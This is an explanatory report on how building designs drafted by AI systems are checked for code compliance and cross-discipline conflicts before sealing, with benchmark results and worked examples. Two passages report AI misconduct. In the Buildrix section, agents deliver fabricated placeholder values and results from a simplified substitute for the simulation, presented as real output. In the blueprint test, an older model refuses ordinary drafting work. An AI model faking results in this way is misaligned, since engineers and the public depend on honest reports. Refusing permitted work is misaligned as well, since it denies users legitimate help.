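# Checking AI-drafted building designs for code compliance and hidden conflicts before an engineer seals them

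## What has to be checked in a building design, and what does a seal certify?

In the United States and Canada, licensed professionals and building departments both check a building's design before construction. Licensed architects and engineers prepare the drawings and calculations, or supervise the people who do, and seal the final version. The seal is a stamp and signature by which the licensee takes legal responsibility for the document. The engineer who seals the final design is the engineer of record. A building department, the public authority that reviews plans and issues building permits, then compares the sealed documents with the building code. AI systems now draft some architectural, structural and mechanical designs, but a licensee must still check and seal them before construction.

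### From brief to permit

In a hypothetical project, a private owner wants a two-storey office building in Austin, Texas, with 12,000 square feet of floor. The owner's brief gives the site, the budget and the list of rooms, which includes a file storage room upstairs. An architect lays out the rooms, stairs, exits and fire-rated walls. A structural engineer sizes the foundation, columns, beams and connections. Mechanical, electrical and plumbing engineers, often from a single firm, design the cooling, power, lighting and pipes.

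Texas law divides responsibility in much the same way. The statute, reprinted in the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026), makes engineers responsible for the structural, mechanical, electrical, fire suppression and geotechnical plans, and for the foundation and plumbing design. With a few exceptions, engineers may not practise architecture. Either engineers or architects may be responsible for some sheets, including site plans and the life safety plans with their code analysis.

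Whether the law requires a licensed engineer or architect depends on the building's size. A building is exempt from the engineering requirement if it has one storey, no more than 5,000 square feet and no clear span over 24 feet on the narrow side. The Austin office is too tall and too big to qualify, so its engineering plans need engineers' seals. The limit applies to the whole building, so a tenant refitting a small unit inside a larger building also needs sealed plans, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Commercial Building Plans*. The requirement for an architect starts at a larger size. For private commercial buildings, the flowchart in the Texas Board of Architectural Examiners' *When to Engage an Architect or Approved Engineer* (2024) puts the threshold at more than two storeys or more than 20,000 square feet. State law would therefore let this owner do without an architect, but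 the city might not. WABO's *2024 IBC Update*, a training document from Washington State's building officials, explains that the current model code authorises the building official to demand submittals stamped by a design professional.

Someone also has to make the parts of the design fit together. The City of Boise's *Registered Design Professional* tells owners to name one licensed architect or engineer to review and coordinate all the consultants' documents. The code calls this person the "registered design professional in responsible charge". In licensing law, "responsible charge" has a narrower meaning, which is the control over engineering decisions that a licensee must have exercised before sealing the work.

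The package then goes to the building department. In Carrollton, another Texas city, the *Submittal Requirements* for a new commercial building call for civil, architectural, structural, mechanical, electrical and plumbing documents, each as its own PDF and all signed, sealed and dated. A California city's 2022 ordinance, *Adopt Section [A] 107 of the 2022 California Building Code*, requires drawings to show in detail that the work will conform to the code. For an office, they must show every exit route and the number of occupants in every room. Under the ordinance, the building official examines the documents, or has someone else do it, and marks the approved set "Reviewed for Code Compliance".

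In practice, several reviewers check a design, each covering one discipline. The City of Tucson's *Permit Review Detail* (2025) lists separate building, electrical, mechanical, plumbing, zoning, water and fire reviews for one commercial permit, all finished within about nine days of one another in late October. Problems in one discipline can hold up the whole application. For another application in the City of Tucson's *Permit Review Detail* (2024), reviewers approved the structural, mechanical and plumbing plans but sent back the electrical plans, and the whole application was marked as needing resubmission. The City of New Braunfels' *Commercial Building Permit Flowchart* gives reviewers 20 business days for a first response on a commercial project and starts a new review period for each resubmittal.

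Each reviewer checks whether the documents comply with the code, and so may not notice that ducts on the mechanical sheets run into beams on the structural sheets. The Californian ordinance assigns that check to the coordinating design professional. Some of this coordination happens after the permit is issued, because designers may, with the official's consent, defer parts of the package, such as roof trusses that a manufacturer will design later. The coordinating professional reviews the deferred documents for "general conformance" with the design and forwards them to the official, whose approval installers must wait for. A change during construction that departs from the approved set goes back to the department as an amended set.

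### Which code, and what kind of rule

Most American building departments work from the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that has no legal force until a government adopts it. Its publisher, the International Code Council, revises it every three years. Governments then review the new edition, add or change provisions, set an effective date and enact it. They usually adopt it by reference, so the law cites the model code's title and edition and prints only the local changes. A designer therefore has to read the model code and the local amendments together.

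Texas shows how many layers this can produce. A state law, *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 214.216*, adopts the IBC as it stood on May 1, 2012 for commercial buildings in municipalities. A city may add, modify or remove requirements by ordinance after a public hearing, and may adopt later editions. In Austin, the 2024 IBC with local amendments took effect on July 10, 2025, according to the City of Austin's *Building Technical Codes*. Austin takes its mechanical and plumbing rules from the Uniform codes, which a different organisation publishes, and its electrical rules from the 2023 National Electrical Code. The imaginary office has to satisfy all of Austin's codes.

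The applicable edition of the International Building Code (IBC) varies by state. The International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) lists the 2018 edition for West Virginia, the 2021 edition for Wisconsin and the 2024 edition for Wyoming. Every state has adopted at least one of the Council's codes, but the American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map* notes that the method and scope of adoption vary considerably. In August 2026 the Council announced, in *2027 International Codes® Add Provisions to Accelerate Off-Site Construction* (2026), that the next editions would appear later that year. A claim that a design "complies with the IBC" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the place, the edition and the date of submission.

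Small differences in wording can also matter. Butler's *AIBD 2*, a proposal to change the model text on who must prepare the drawings, reproduces that text, which requires a design professional where the jurisdiction's statutes do. The Californian city's version instead requires one where the building official does. A checker who had only the model text would look in the statutes for a requirement that the building official sets.

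The City of Austin's *International Building Code (IBC) (2024 Amendments)* (2024) explains that the IBC contains both prescriptive and performance-related requirements. A prescriptive requirement sets a measurable standard. For example, most exit doors must have a clear opening at least 32 inches wide, and anyone with the door schedule and the code can check that.

A performance provision states a result and leaves the means to the designer. Contracting Business' *City of Austin Mandates Air Conditioning in All Homes* describes one from Austin's 2025 amendments, which requires buildings to have air conditioning that can keep the indoor temperature below a set maximum. This isn't purely a performance provision, because it names the equipment, but the designer still chooses the type and size of the system, the glass and the insulation. To check the result, an engineer has to calculate how much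 heat enters the building on a hot day, using assumptions about the weather, the sun on the windows and the number of people inside that could reasonably differ between competent engineers.

Section 104.2.3 of the 2024 International Building Code, reprinted in the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code Errata Complete* (2024), permits a design that the code does not prescribe if the code does not specifically prohibit it and the building official has approved it. A checker who finds a mismatch between a drawing and a rule therefore needs to find out whether such an approval exists before calling the mismatch a fault.

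### Models and measures

A conventional drawing shows a door as a few lines and an arc. In a building information model (BIM), which is a 3D digital model, the door is an object with data such as its type, material and fire rating. Architects and engineers usually build separate models in different programs and exchange them in IFC, an open file format. Clash detection software can then check the models for objects from different disciplines that overlap or are too close together. The permit office may not receive this data, however. Carrollton, for example, asks for PDFs, which show the door only as lines.

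The basic measure for a structural member is its utilisation ratio, the load effect on the member divided by its capacity. Suppose a floor beam in the office has to resist 90 kip-feet of bending (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force) and can resist 120. Its ratio is 90/120, or 0.75, so it passes. It would fail if the ratio were above 1.0.

Two further measures describe how well a person or program checks a design. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. Recall is the share of real problems that are reported. If a design contains 20 faults, and a checker reports 30 problems of which 15 are real, precision is 15/30, or 50%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Low precision wastes the engineer's time on false alarms, while low recall leaves faults in the building. Precision is much easier to measure, because someone can go through the 30 reports one by one. Measuring recall requires knowing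 about the five faults the checker missed, which usually means planting faults in advance or doing a second, more thorough search.

### Four kinds of fault

Design faults differ in what a checker needs in order to see them, and it helps to sort them that way.

- *Breach of a code provision.* An exit door in the office gives a clear opening of 30 inches where the code demands 32. The design and the right edition of the code are enough to find it.
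- *Conflict between disciplines.* The mechanical engineer runs a duct through the space where the structural engineer has put a steel beam. Each set of drawings may be faultless alone, so the checker has to lay one over the other.
- *Wrong input or assumption.* The structural engineer designs the upstairs file room for an ordinary office load of 50 pounds per square foot. The brief calls for storage, for which the IBC requires at least 125. Only someone who goes back to the brief will notice.
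- *Omission.* The electrical drawings leave out something the building needs. In one real case a plan reviewer for the City of Tucson (2023) told the designers to show emergency lights in the electrical equipment room, and cited section 1008.3.3 of the 2018 IBC.

The last example is also a breach, as the citation shows, but it belongs with the omissions because nothing drawn on the sheet is wrong. A reviewer can catch a narrow door by measuring it, but will notice that the lights are missing only if they know lights are required.

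Wrong inputs are hard to catch because the calculations that follow from them can be correct. Suppose the beam with the ratio of 0.75 holds up the file room, and the floor weighs 60 pounds per square foot. The engineer has designed for a total of 60 + 50 = 110, but the true total is 60 + 125 = 185, which is 1.68 times as much. Bending rises in proportion to load, so the true utilisation ratio is about 1.26. The beam fails by a wide margin, yet a reviewer who repeats the arithmetic from the stated load will still get 0.75. A snow load copied from a project in another county causes the same kind of error.

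### What the seal asserts

A sealed drawing can contain any of these faults without making the seal false. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures*, the seal's purpose is to assure the user that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work, and to identify the scope of that work. By sealing, the engineer takes "full professional responsibility". When several licensees have worked on one document, each seals it and notes the part they controlled. The Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents* has a similar rule for shared sheets.

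In New York, a seal certifies the content of a drawing as well as who made it. According to the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*, a seal and signature indicate that the work is accurate, conforms to the codes in force at submission and follows customary standards of practice. This holds only "to the best of the licensee's knowledge and ability", so an engineer who worked carefully and missed the file room has not made a false statement.

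The profession has been keen to keep that qualification. In a position statement, the National Society of Professional Engineers, NSPE (2010), argues that engineers cannot warrant perfection because their work rests on judgement, and should not give guarantees because professional liability insurance excludes claims based on them. It accepts that negligent engineers must pay for the damage they cause. California has put much the same view into law. Under *Section 6735.5* of its Business and Professions Code, an engineer who "certifies" something expresses a professional opinion and gives no warranty.

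Canadian courts have had to decide what other people may infer from an engineer's seal. *The Purpose of the Professional Engineer's Seal* (Vera, 2019) describes two of these cases for Ontario's engineers. In the first, from 1993, a highway contractor blamed its losses on errors in the drawings and sued both the engineering firm and the individual engineers who had sealed them. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with the contractor against the firm but dismissed the claim against the engineers. The court held that a seal attests that a qualified engineer prepared the drawing and "is not a guarantee of accuracy".

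The second case concerned a hotel addition with structural defects so serious that the hotel had to close. The design engineers admitted negligence and their firm settled. The owner, Hilton Canada, also sued the city, arguing that its building department should never have approved the plans. The department had given the plans only a cursory review because they carried a seal, as was city policy. In 1998 the Ontario court dismissed the claim, finding it reasonable for the city to rely on the engineers' expertise given its limited staff and money.

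## What can AI draft now, and what mistakes does it leave in the design?

Until 2026, AI models could make convincing pictures of buildings but not the scaled drawings a builder works from. The best models can now draw a full set of plans for a simple house. They can also write the input files that engineering software uses to calculate the forces in a frame or the temperatures in an air-conditioning system. Their drafts still contain mistakes, often in work that looks finished.

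### Thirteen models draw the same house

*AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how 13 models handled the same drafting job. Gallagher, an architect, gave each one the same prompt and folder, which held his rough sketches of a simple house and, as a reference, a full set of construction drawings he had made years earlier for a different house. In his view, an experienced drafter could have produced a complete set for permitting and construction from the sketches. The models generated their drawings directly, without existing CAD (computer-aided design) software.

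The oldest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 from 2024, refused to produce drawings. The models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly drew simple, cartoonish ones, and every model released before September 2026 made significant errors in the basic layout of the floor plans. The September models avoided such errors, except for Grok 4.7, whose output was weak in general and whose elevations (the drawings of the outside faces) were especially bad. Only Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, drew the dual-pitch roof correctly. Its first draft had errors at the rakes and eaves (the sloping and level edges of the roof), which it fixed after Gallagher marked them.

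Gallagher gave the worst models no feedback, some of the others a little, and Opus 5.5 the most, because it had produced the best first draft. It received several written comments and two rounds of redlining, in which a senior architect marks corrections on a draft. Gallagher concedes that a test without feedback would have been more rigorous, but he wanted to see how useful the models would be in an office, where redlining junior employees' work is normal. He found the flaws similar to those of "a talented but inexperienced person".

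The finished sets don't allow a fair ranking, because Opus 5.5's set includes more of Gallagher's own corrections. The first drafts are a better comparison, and Opus 5.5 led there too. Gallagher judges Opus 5.5's final set good enough to obtain a building permit, but this is one architect's opinion of one simple house after he had corrected the drawings himself, not a building department's decision. The test was also limited to drafting, since the sketches already settled the design and the task did not include calculating whether the rafters could carry their load or sizing the heating and cooling.

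### From one edit to a whole set

Several startups also aim to automate engineering work. According to Commercial Observer's *Proptech AI Has Designs on Architecture*, Spacial AI in Palo Alto wants to replace structural, mechanical, electrical and plumbing engineers in building design. Fortune's *Swedish startup automating mechanical, electrical, and plumbing design* (2025) covers Endra, which works on commercial buildings. Blueprints AI advertises "code-compliant construction documents for building permits", generated from sketches, photos, CAD files or a written description. The company says the documents adhere to the International Building Code, California's building code, the Americans with Disabilities Act and local zoning rules. These are marketing claims, not test results.

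A tool that drafts every discipline would be most useful if it could regenerate every affected sheet after a single edit. That is harder than drawing the first version, because the numbers in a design depend on one another. Suppose the architect of the Austin office stretches a bay so that a floor beam spans 33 feet instead of 30. Under a uniform load, bending rises with the square of the span, so it increases by 21%, and the beam's utilisation ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.91. If the engineer then picks a deeper beam, the ducts below it have less room.

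*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this task on bridge and tunnel drawings. Each model received an existing sheet, images of the rest of the drawing set and a changed dimension, such as a slab widened from 325 to 350 cm, and had to produce the new sheet. A program then compared the result with the sheet the human designers had drawn. Over 19 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 48% of the changed values correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol 49%.

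The same two models were very good at copying. They averaged 91 and 90 points out of 100 when rebuilding 232 printed pages as editable files. GPT-6 Astra also answered 93% to 95% of questions about what the drawings showed. In the design tasks, both models removed more than 80% of the old values that had to go, so they mostly found what the edit affected but miscalculated the new numbers. The overall page score also counts everything that should have stayed the same, and both models would have scored higher on it by returning the old sheet unchanged.

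In one task, an edit to the reinforcement in an abutment cap, a concrete beam at the end of a bridge, lengthened one type of bar from 3,430 to 5,042 mm. In the designers' version, the cap became wider and skewed. GPT-6 Astra got three types of bar right but kept the cap rectangular, so it calculated 7,902 mm for another type that should have been 8,712 mm and left a further type unchanged. These errors made every total in the schedule wrong. A reviewer who only added up the columns would not find that the cap's shape was the cause.

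Two other weaknesses matter to anyone who takes over such a file. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt whole sets of 5 to 14 pages, it reproduced 85% of the values that appear on more than one page, so some sheets no longer agreed with others. AI agents also have trouble with cross-document coordination when they check designs, according to *AEC-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also put many lines on the wrong layer. CAD layers group objects of one kind, such as reinforcement or dimensions, so that an engineer can select or hide them together. Layer errors don't show in print, but an engineer who selects all the reinforcement to change it will miss any bars on the wrong layer.

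Zheng and colleagues used a small sample of nineteen design tasks and tested no Claude or Gemini models. Each model submitted once, without the redlining that Gallagher gave Opus 5.5. Their scoring does not cover structural adequacy or code compliance, so a design with a perfect score could still fail on either.

### Structural models

To analyse a frame, an engineer describes it to a program as a list of joints, members, supports and loads, and the program calculates the forces. Language models do badly when they do the calculations themselves. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 on eight beam problems and found that it had a qualitative grasp of the subject but was unreliable over repeated runs. Results were much better when the model wrote code for analysis software instead. Most later work uses this method,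 which moves the risk of error from the arithmetic to the description of the structure. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), which used 20 frame problems, reports that errors build up as modelling steps increase.

Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, wrote descriptions of ten irregular building frames of up to seven storeys and ran each ten times. They counted a run as correct only if every monitored result came within 1% of the value from a model they had built by hand. Their own system, which splits the job among several small language models (one for columns, one for loads and so on) with automatic checks in between, was correct in 90% of runs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to write the whole input file in one go, were never correct.

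That zero is weaker evidence about structural ability than it seems. The analysis program, SAP2000, accepts a file only if the names of its data tables match exactly, and it could import just 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. The researchers' system had a template of the correct syntax in its instructions. Newer versions of both general models have also come out since. Still, some of the errors were in the building design, not the file format. In one run GPT-5.4 extended an atrium across all five bays of the middle row instead of three, and Gemini left out numerous girders.

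The specialised system failed in 10% of runs, and these failures are more worrying for a reviewer than a file that won't open. In some runs it gave columns the section properties of beams, and in others it left out loads or added unspecified ones. The analysis still runs when a load is missing, but the calculated forces are lower, so the members that should have carried the load appear to have spare capacity.

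In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how often plausible structural models are correct by running nine language models on 50 standard structural jobs, three times each, for 1,350 runs in all. With only generic instructions, the language models produced a structural model in 87% of runs but matched the reference in only 25%, so more than two-thirds of the structural models were wrong in some respect. In 22% of runs, the work passed every check through to the final report.

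With the researchers' full system, which adds specialised guidance and validation, 83% of runs passed everything. GPT-5.5 reached 91%, Claude Opus 4.8 87% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 97%. Because the full system differs from the generic one in several ways, it's unclear from the comparison which part helped most. Only 67% of the combinations of job and language model succeeded in all three runs, so an engineer who checks one good result from such a system can't assume that the next run of the same job will be good.

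Analysis is also only part of structural design. Geng and colleagues specified the properties of every beam and column in advance, so their test did not involve choosing member sizes. The test included no shear walls or bracing, which many buildings rely on to resist wind and earthquakes.

### Mechanical systems

An air-conditioning design can fail in a similar way. *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 14 air-handling systems. Each model received a plain-language description of the system and a guide to sizing the equipment, then wrote a specification listing the equipment, its sizes and its connections. Software built a simulation from the specification, which passed if the simulated temperatures, dew points and air flows were close enough to those of a reference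 system that the model never saw. The researchers set the tolerance by varying the reference sizes by 20% in each direction and measuring how much the results changed.

In each trial, a model whose specification failed could use the error message to try again, up to three times. Each model had five trials on each system, or 70 in all.

| Model | Passed on first try | Passed within three repairs |
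|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.0% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4% | 7.1% |

The second column is probably too optimistic for real projects. When a simulation ran but gave the wrong temperatures, the error message included the range containing the right answer. An engineer designing a new building has no hidden reference to supply that range. Some of the repairs would still carry over to real projects, because all of GPT-6.1 Sol's failed first tries broke down before the simulation settled, and ordinary software reports such errors. The low scores also need careful interpretation, since 30 of DeepSeek's 35 failed trials included an attempt cut off by a limit on output length.

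All the models except the smallest wrote specifications that software could build in at least 98.6% of trials. In about half of the failed trials, the simulation ran normally but settled at the wrong state. Such simulations were up to 13 °C off in one system, and in another the supply air was 18.8 °C too warm. Most of these failures involved a desiccant rotor, a wheel of absorbent material that dries the air for places such as battery factories. Ordinary offices don't need one, and the models passed 169 of 200 trials in the five systems without a working rotor.

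The instructions may be partly to blame. The sizing guide called for an extra-large heater in certain conditions. Three of the systems appeared to meet those conditions, but their reference designs used the standard heater. Models that applied the exception, as a junior engineer with the same guide might well have done, produced designs that overheated the air and failed. These three systems accounted for nearly all the rotor failures of the three best models.

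Joo and colleagues tested equipment selection and sizing, not duct routing through ceilings, so their results don't show how often an AI-drafted duct would run into a beam.

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with engineers on eight jobs that the engineers had already completed, mostly in energy modelling and building controls. Six models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families averaged 78 points out of 100, against 84 for the engineers. The agents took nine minutes on average, while the engineers reported taking 8 to 160 hours. The agents met every passing threshold in 79% of runs. The engineers' rate was 100% because the study included only jobs where the engineer's own work passed.

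The agents averaged 27 points when they worked from the engineers' original requests and 75 after the engineers had clarified them. Much of the difference came from the form of the output, such as one combined file where the engineer wanted seven, so it does not mean that the engineering was bad. But none of the original requests was complete, and an agent guesses at whatever its instructions leave out. In the Austin office, a brief that said "second floor, offices and storage" without marking which room was which could easily lead an agent to use the wrong floor load.

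Agents also sometimes invented results. When they could not reach a weather service or simulation program that the job required, they sometimes filled the output files with placeholder values. Nine runs on one job did this, and the files passed the format checks. On another job, eight runs delivered results from a simplified substitute for the simulation. A table of cooling loads made this way would look the same as a calculated one, so a reviewer needs the simulation record as well as the table. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem could grow as agents improve, because engineers may trust the results more and spend less time checking them.

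### How the method affects the fault

In most of these tests, a language model writes code or a structured file, which other software turns into a drawing or a calculation. The typical fault is a wrong entry in an otherwise orderly file, such as a section assigned to the wrong member, a missing load or a number in the wrong unit. Joo and colleagues cite a supply temperature of 16 °C written as 16 K, which is about −257 °C. A range check would catch that error, but not an office load of 50 pounds per square foot entered for a file room, because 50 is an ordinary value.

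Room layouts made this way also have faults. In *Text-to-Layout* (2025), a language model turned written requests into coordinates, and a script used them to model a house in Revit, a common building information modeling program. Early results included a plan with too many partitions and poor circulation. The researchers then added rules to the script that changed the layout wherever a path was blocked or too narrow. Such rules work well for faults that someone has thought of and can measure.

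A second method is to train a generator on many existing plans so that it learns the usual room arrangements. Drafted, a San Francisco startup founded in 2025, offers a generator of house plans and elevations. The likely weakness of this method is that a plan can closely resemble thousands of real ones and still breach the code, because the examples come from different places and were drawn under different editions of the code. If many of them have 30-inch doors, the generator will tend to draw 30-inch doors unless a separate rule widens them. The output doesn't show which code provision, if any, a dimension was meant to satisfy.

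The third method is optimisation. A program proposes member sizes, runs them through analysis software and adjusts them based on the utilisation ratios until it finds the cheapest or lightest design that passes. Language models can run this loop too. Geng and colleagues cite studies in which groups of language models designed reinforced concrete to a code and optimised concrete beams. The result should satisfy every limit entered, so its faults tend to come from missing limits. For example, a deep, slender beam uses steel efficiently, so optimising without a limit on depth may produce a beam that fills the space the mechanical engineer needs for ducts.

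Optimisation also removes spare capacity that might have absorbed a mistake. The beam under the Austin file room had a calculated ratio of 0.75, but the true load was 1.68 times the assumed one, so the true ratio was 1.26. An optimiser using the same wrong load would have trimmed the beam until its calculated ratio was just under the limit, say 0.98, and the true ratio would then have been about 1.65.

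## How does software test a design against a written building code?

Automated compliance checking uses software to test a design against code provisions. The software usually works on a building information model in IFC format, not on the PDFs that offices such as Carrollton's ask for. Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, examined five such systems and divided checking into four stages: interpreting the rule, preparing the model, executing the rule and reporting the result. Alnuzha (2025) describes these stages as the basis of the most advanced tools, such as Solibri, a widely used commercial checker.

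### From a sentence to a verdict

An American accessibility rule requires stair risers, the vertical faces of the steps, to be between 100 and 180 mm high. A programmer interprets the rule by turning it into an instruction to find every riser, read its height and report any height outside the range. The programmer also has to decide which stairs count and how much tolerance to allow. Solihin and Eastman (2016) point out that interpretation requires knowledge from experts on the rules, and that many research papers neglect this step. If the programmer misreads a rule, the software repeats the error on every building it checks, which does more harm than a mistake in one design.

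Converting units can also cause errors. The ASHRAE 90.1 energy standard has imperial and metric versions, and Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic Building Code Review* that 25,000 square feet in the first corresponds to 2,300 square metres in the second. These areas are not quite equal, so a building of 2,310 square metres (about 24,865 square feet) is above the metric figure but below the imperial one. Software that converts units instead of consulting the right version will misjudge such a building.

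The next stage, preparing the model, means getting the building's data into a form the rule can use. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) tested 16 checks written by a language model on 12 building models. Many of the problems would trouble a human programmer too. The check on slab thickness missed all three faulty slabs in the test buildings because the thickness was stored under the German label *Dicke*. For one stair, the standard property gave a riser height of 0.55 m, about knee height, while another property gave a maximum of 0.18 m. A program that reads only the first value will report a fault that isn't there.

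Models also leave out facts that a person would see at a glance. For example, the software can count a room's doors only if the model records which doors belong to which room, and some of the models had incomplete records. Fuchs and colleagues told habitable rooms from corridors by matching room names against a list of patterns, which fails when designers choose names that don't fit the patterns.

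During execution, the software runs the rule on the prepared data. The common errors at this stage are geometric. Many of the checks in the same study relied on rough shapes such as bounding boxes, the smallest upright boxes that enclose an object. A box around an L-shaped room includes floor outside the room, so a wheelchair might seem to have space to turn where it would hit a wall. Rough geometry affected 7 of the 16 rules. However, Fuchs and colleagues treated Solibri's results as correct, so some mismatches may be differences of interpretation rather than errors.

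The software usually reports a list of objects that fail. An empty list could mean that the design has no faults or that the software lacked the data to check for them. *In Search of Open and Practical Language-Driven BIM-Based Automated Rule Checking Systems* (Solihin, Dimyadi and Lee, 2018) reprints a rule that shows how this can happen. The rule reports a failure if the walk to the stairs on any floor is longer than 50 metres, but only if every floor in the model has a distance recorded. If the third floor has a 70-metre walk and the fourth floor's distance is blank, the rule reports nothing about either floor. A separate rule has to report the missing distance, or the user will assume the design passed. SICAD, an American program from the 1980s, avoided this problem by prompting the user for any missing data.

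### Four classes of rule

Some provisions are much harder to program than others. *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) sorts them into four classes by what the software has to do. The first three examples in the table come from the rules that Fuchs and colleagues tested.

| Class | What the software has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a value stored in the model | Each stair riser is 100 to 180 mm high |
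| 2 | Derive a simple value from stored data | A room of 50 square metres or more has at least two doors |
| 3 | Construct geometry or data that the model doesn't contain | A wheelchair turning circle 1,525 mm across fits in the room |
| 4 | Show that a proposed solution is acceptable | Everyone can leave before smoke blocks the exits |

A model contains walls and furniture but no turning circles, so for the third example the software has to construct a circle and look for a space where it fits. To measure walking distances, the software must first find the routes people could take around walls and through doors.

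The smoke example has no stored or measurable answer. An engineer has to assume where the fire starts, how fast it grows and how quickly people react. Software can then simulate the smoke and the evacuation and compare the times. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether a margin of, say, 40 seconds is enough.

A rule's class reflects its difficulty only if the model contains the data it should. If nobody entered the riser heights, the software has to measure the steps from their geometry, and a Class 1 rule becomes as hard to check as one from a higher class. Fuchs and colleagues warn of this problem for the first two classes.

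### A dining room labelled as storage

A restaurant designed under the 2024 International Building Code might have a dining room of 3,000 square feet. Whether the room may have a single exit depends mainly on how many people it holds. Designers estimate that number, the occupant load, by dividing the floor area by the code's allowance per person, which varies with the use of the room.

The code counts one person for every 15 square feet in a room with tables and chairs, and one for every 300 square feet in an accessory storage area. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1004* lists both figures in the state's version of the table. The 2024 model code keeps them, since a list of changes from iDigHardware, a website about door hardware, shows only one new entry since 2021, for information technology equipment facilities. The 15-square-foot figure applies to net area, which leaves out closets,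 fixed equipment and the like, so this example assumes that all 3,000 square feet are net.

The dining room therefore holds 3,000/15 = 200 people. Under the table in Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1006*, a room for assembly, the category that includes restaurants, may have a single exit only if it holds 49 people or fewer, so the dining room needs two.

If the drafting software has labeled the room "storage", the same division gives 3,000/300 = 10 people. The limit for a storage room with one exit is 29, so one exit passes. According to training slides from the Houston Permitting Center, a storage room that serves a restaurant in practice counts as part of the restaurant, which would raise the limit to 49, but 10 people is below both limits.

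The table also limits how far people may walk before they have a choice of two ways out. The limit is 75 feet for assembly and 100 feet for storage. If the room measures 50 by 60 feet and its only door opens straight outside from the middle of a long wall, the farthest corner is about 58 feet from the door in a straight line. That is within both limits, so this test doesn't reveal the mistake either.

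The software has performed each of these steps correctly, but its result is wrong for the actual building because the model mislabels the dining room. In that room, 200 people would have to leave through one door. The opposite mistake would do less harm. If a storeroom were labelled "dining", the software would flag a missing second exit, and someone would look into it and find the wrong label. The mislabelled dining room produces no warning, so nobody has a reason to look.

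A programmer could add a rule that flags any storage room containing tables and chairs. The rule would catch this case if the designer had put the furniture in the model. An architect glancing at the floor plan would probably see the problem without the rule, because a storeroom beside a restaurant kitchen is rarely 3,000 square feet.

### How structural programs check a member

Engineers had software for checking steel frames long before building information models existed. Dimyadi and Amor (2013), in *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking*, date an important early attempt to 1969, when researchers turned the American Institute of Steel Construction's specification into decision tables, which list the requirement that applies to each combination of conditions. Engineers used the result as a design tool for at least 15 years. The specification suited decision tables because it is procedural,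 with one calculation leading to the next.

A modern program first analyses the frame under each combination of loads, such as full floors with no wind or half-empty floors in a storm. It then calculates each member's capacity from its shape, its steel and the spacing of its supports, and works out its utilisation ratio under each combination. The engineer usually sees the highest ratio for each member.

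Some members need a formula that combines several effects. A column in the Austin office carries weight from above and also bends. When the weight uses at least 20% of the column's capacity, the steel specification adds the two effects like this, for bending in one direction:

utilisation ratio = (axial force / axial capacity) + 8/9 × (bending / bending capacity)

Suppose the weight on a column uses 40% of its axial capacity and the bending uses 60% of its bending capacity. The check adds 8/9 of the bending share to the axial share, so the ratio is 0.40 + 0.53 = 0.93, and the column passes because the ratio is below 1.0. If the bending share rises to 70%, the ratio becomes 1.02 and the column fails, even though the weight and the bending are each below their own limits.

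This work leaves a programmer less to interpret than checking a restaurant's exits does, because the specification already gives the formula. The analysis model is also more likely to hold the necessary data, since the program can't analyse a beam that has no section. An architectural model can produce good drawings without recording which door serves which room. The ratio also shows an engineer that a beam at 0.98 has almost no margin and a beam at 0.40 has plenty, while an exit check gives only a pass or a fail.

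The capacity in the ratio depends on assumptions, just as the load does. A steel beam can resist more bending if a floor slab keeps its top from buckling sideways along its whole length. If the architect later cuts a stair opening beside the beam, part of the beam loses that support. The program will keep reporting the old ratio until someone changes the bracing in the structural model.

Users also can't always see which rules a program applies. Dimyadi and Amor write that in the 1990s, software companies built building-code criteria directly into their engineering programs. Critics objected that this "black box" was hard to inspect and to update when the regulations changed. Later versions let users adjust some of the criteria, so an engineer who relies on the ratios needs to confirm which settings and code edition produced them.

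### Three decades of public systems

Singapore has been trying to automate building approvals since 1995, when its building authority began a project called CORENET. The project's first checker worked on two-dimensional plans and combined artificial intelligence with the CAD technology of the time, according to AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck*. In 2002 the authority replaced it with e-PlanCheck, which read three-dimensional IFC models.

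In 2018, Solihin and colleagues listed recent requests for proposals from three Singapore agencies that were still looking for automated code-checking tools, including an "Intelligent Code Checking System" for the planning authority. They concluded that progress on automated rule checking was still largely confined to research and named the high cost of development as a current problem.

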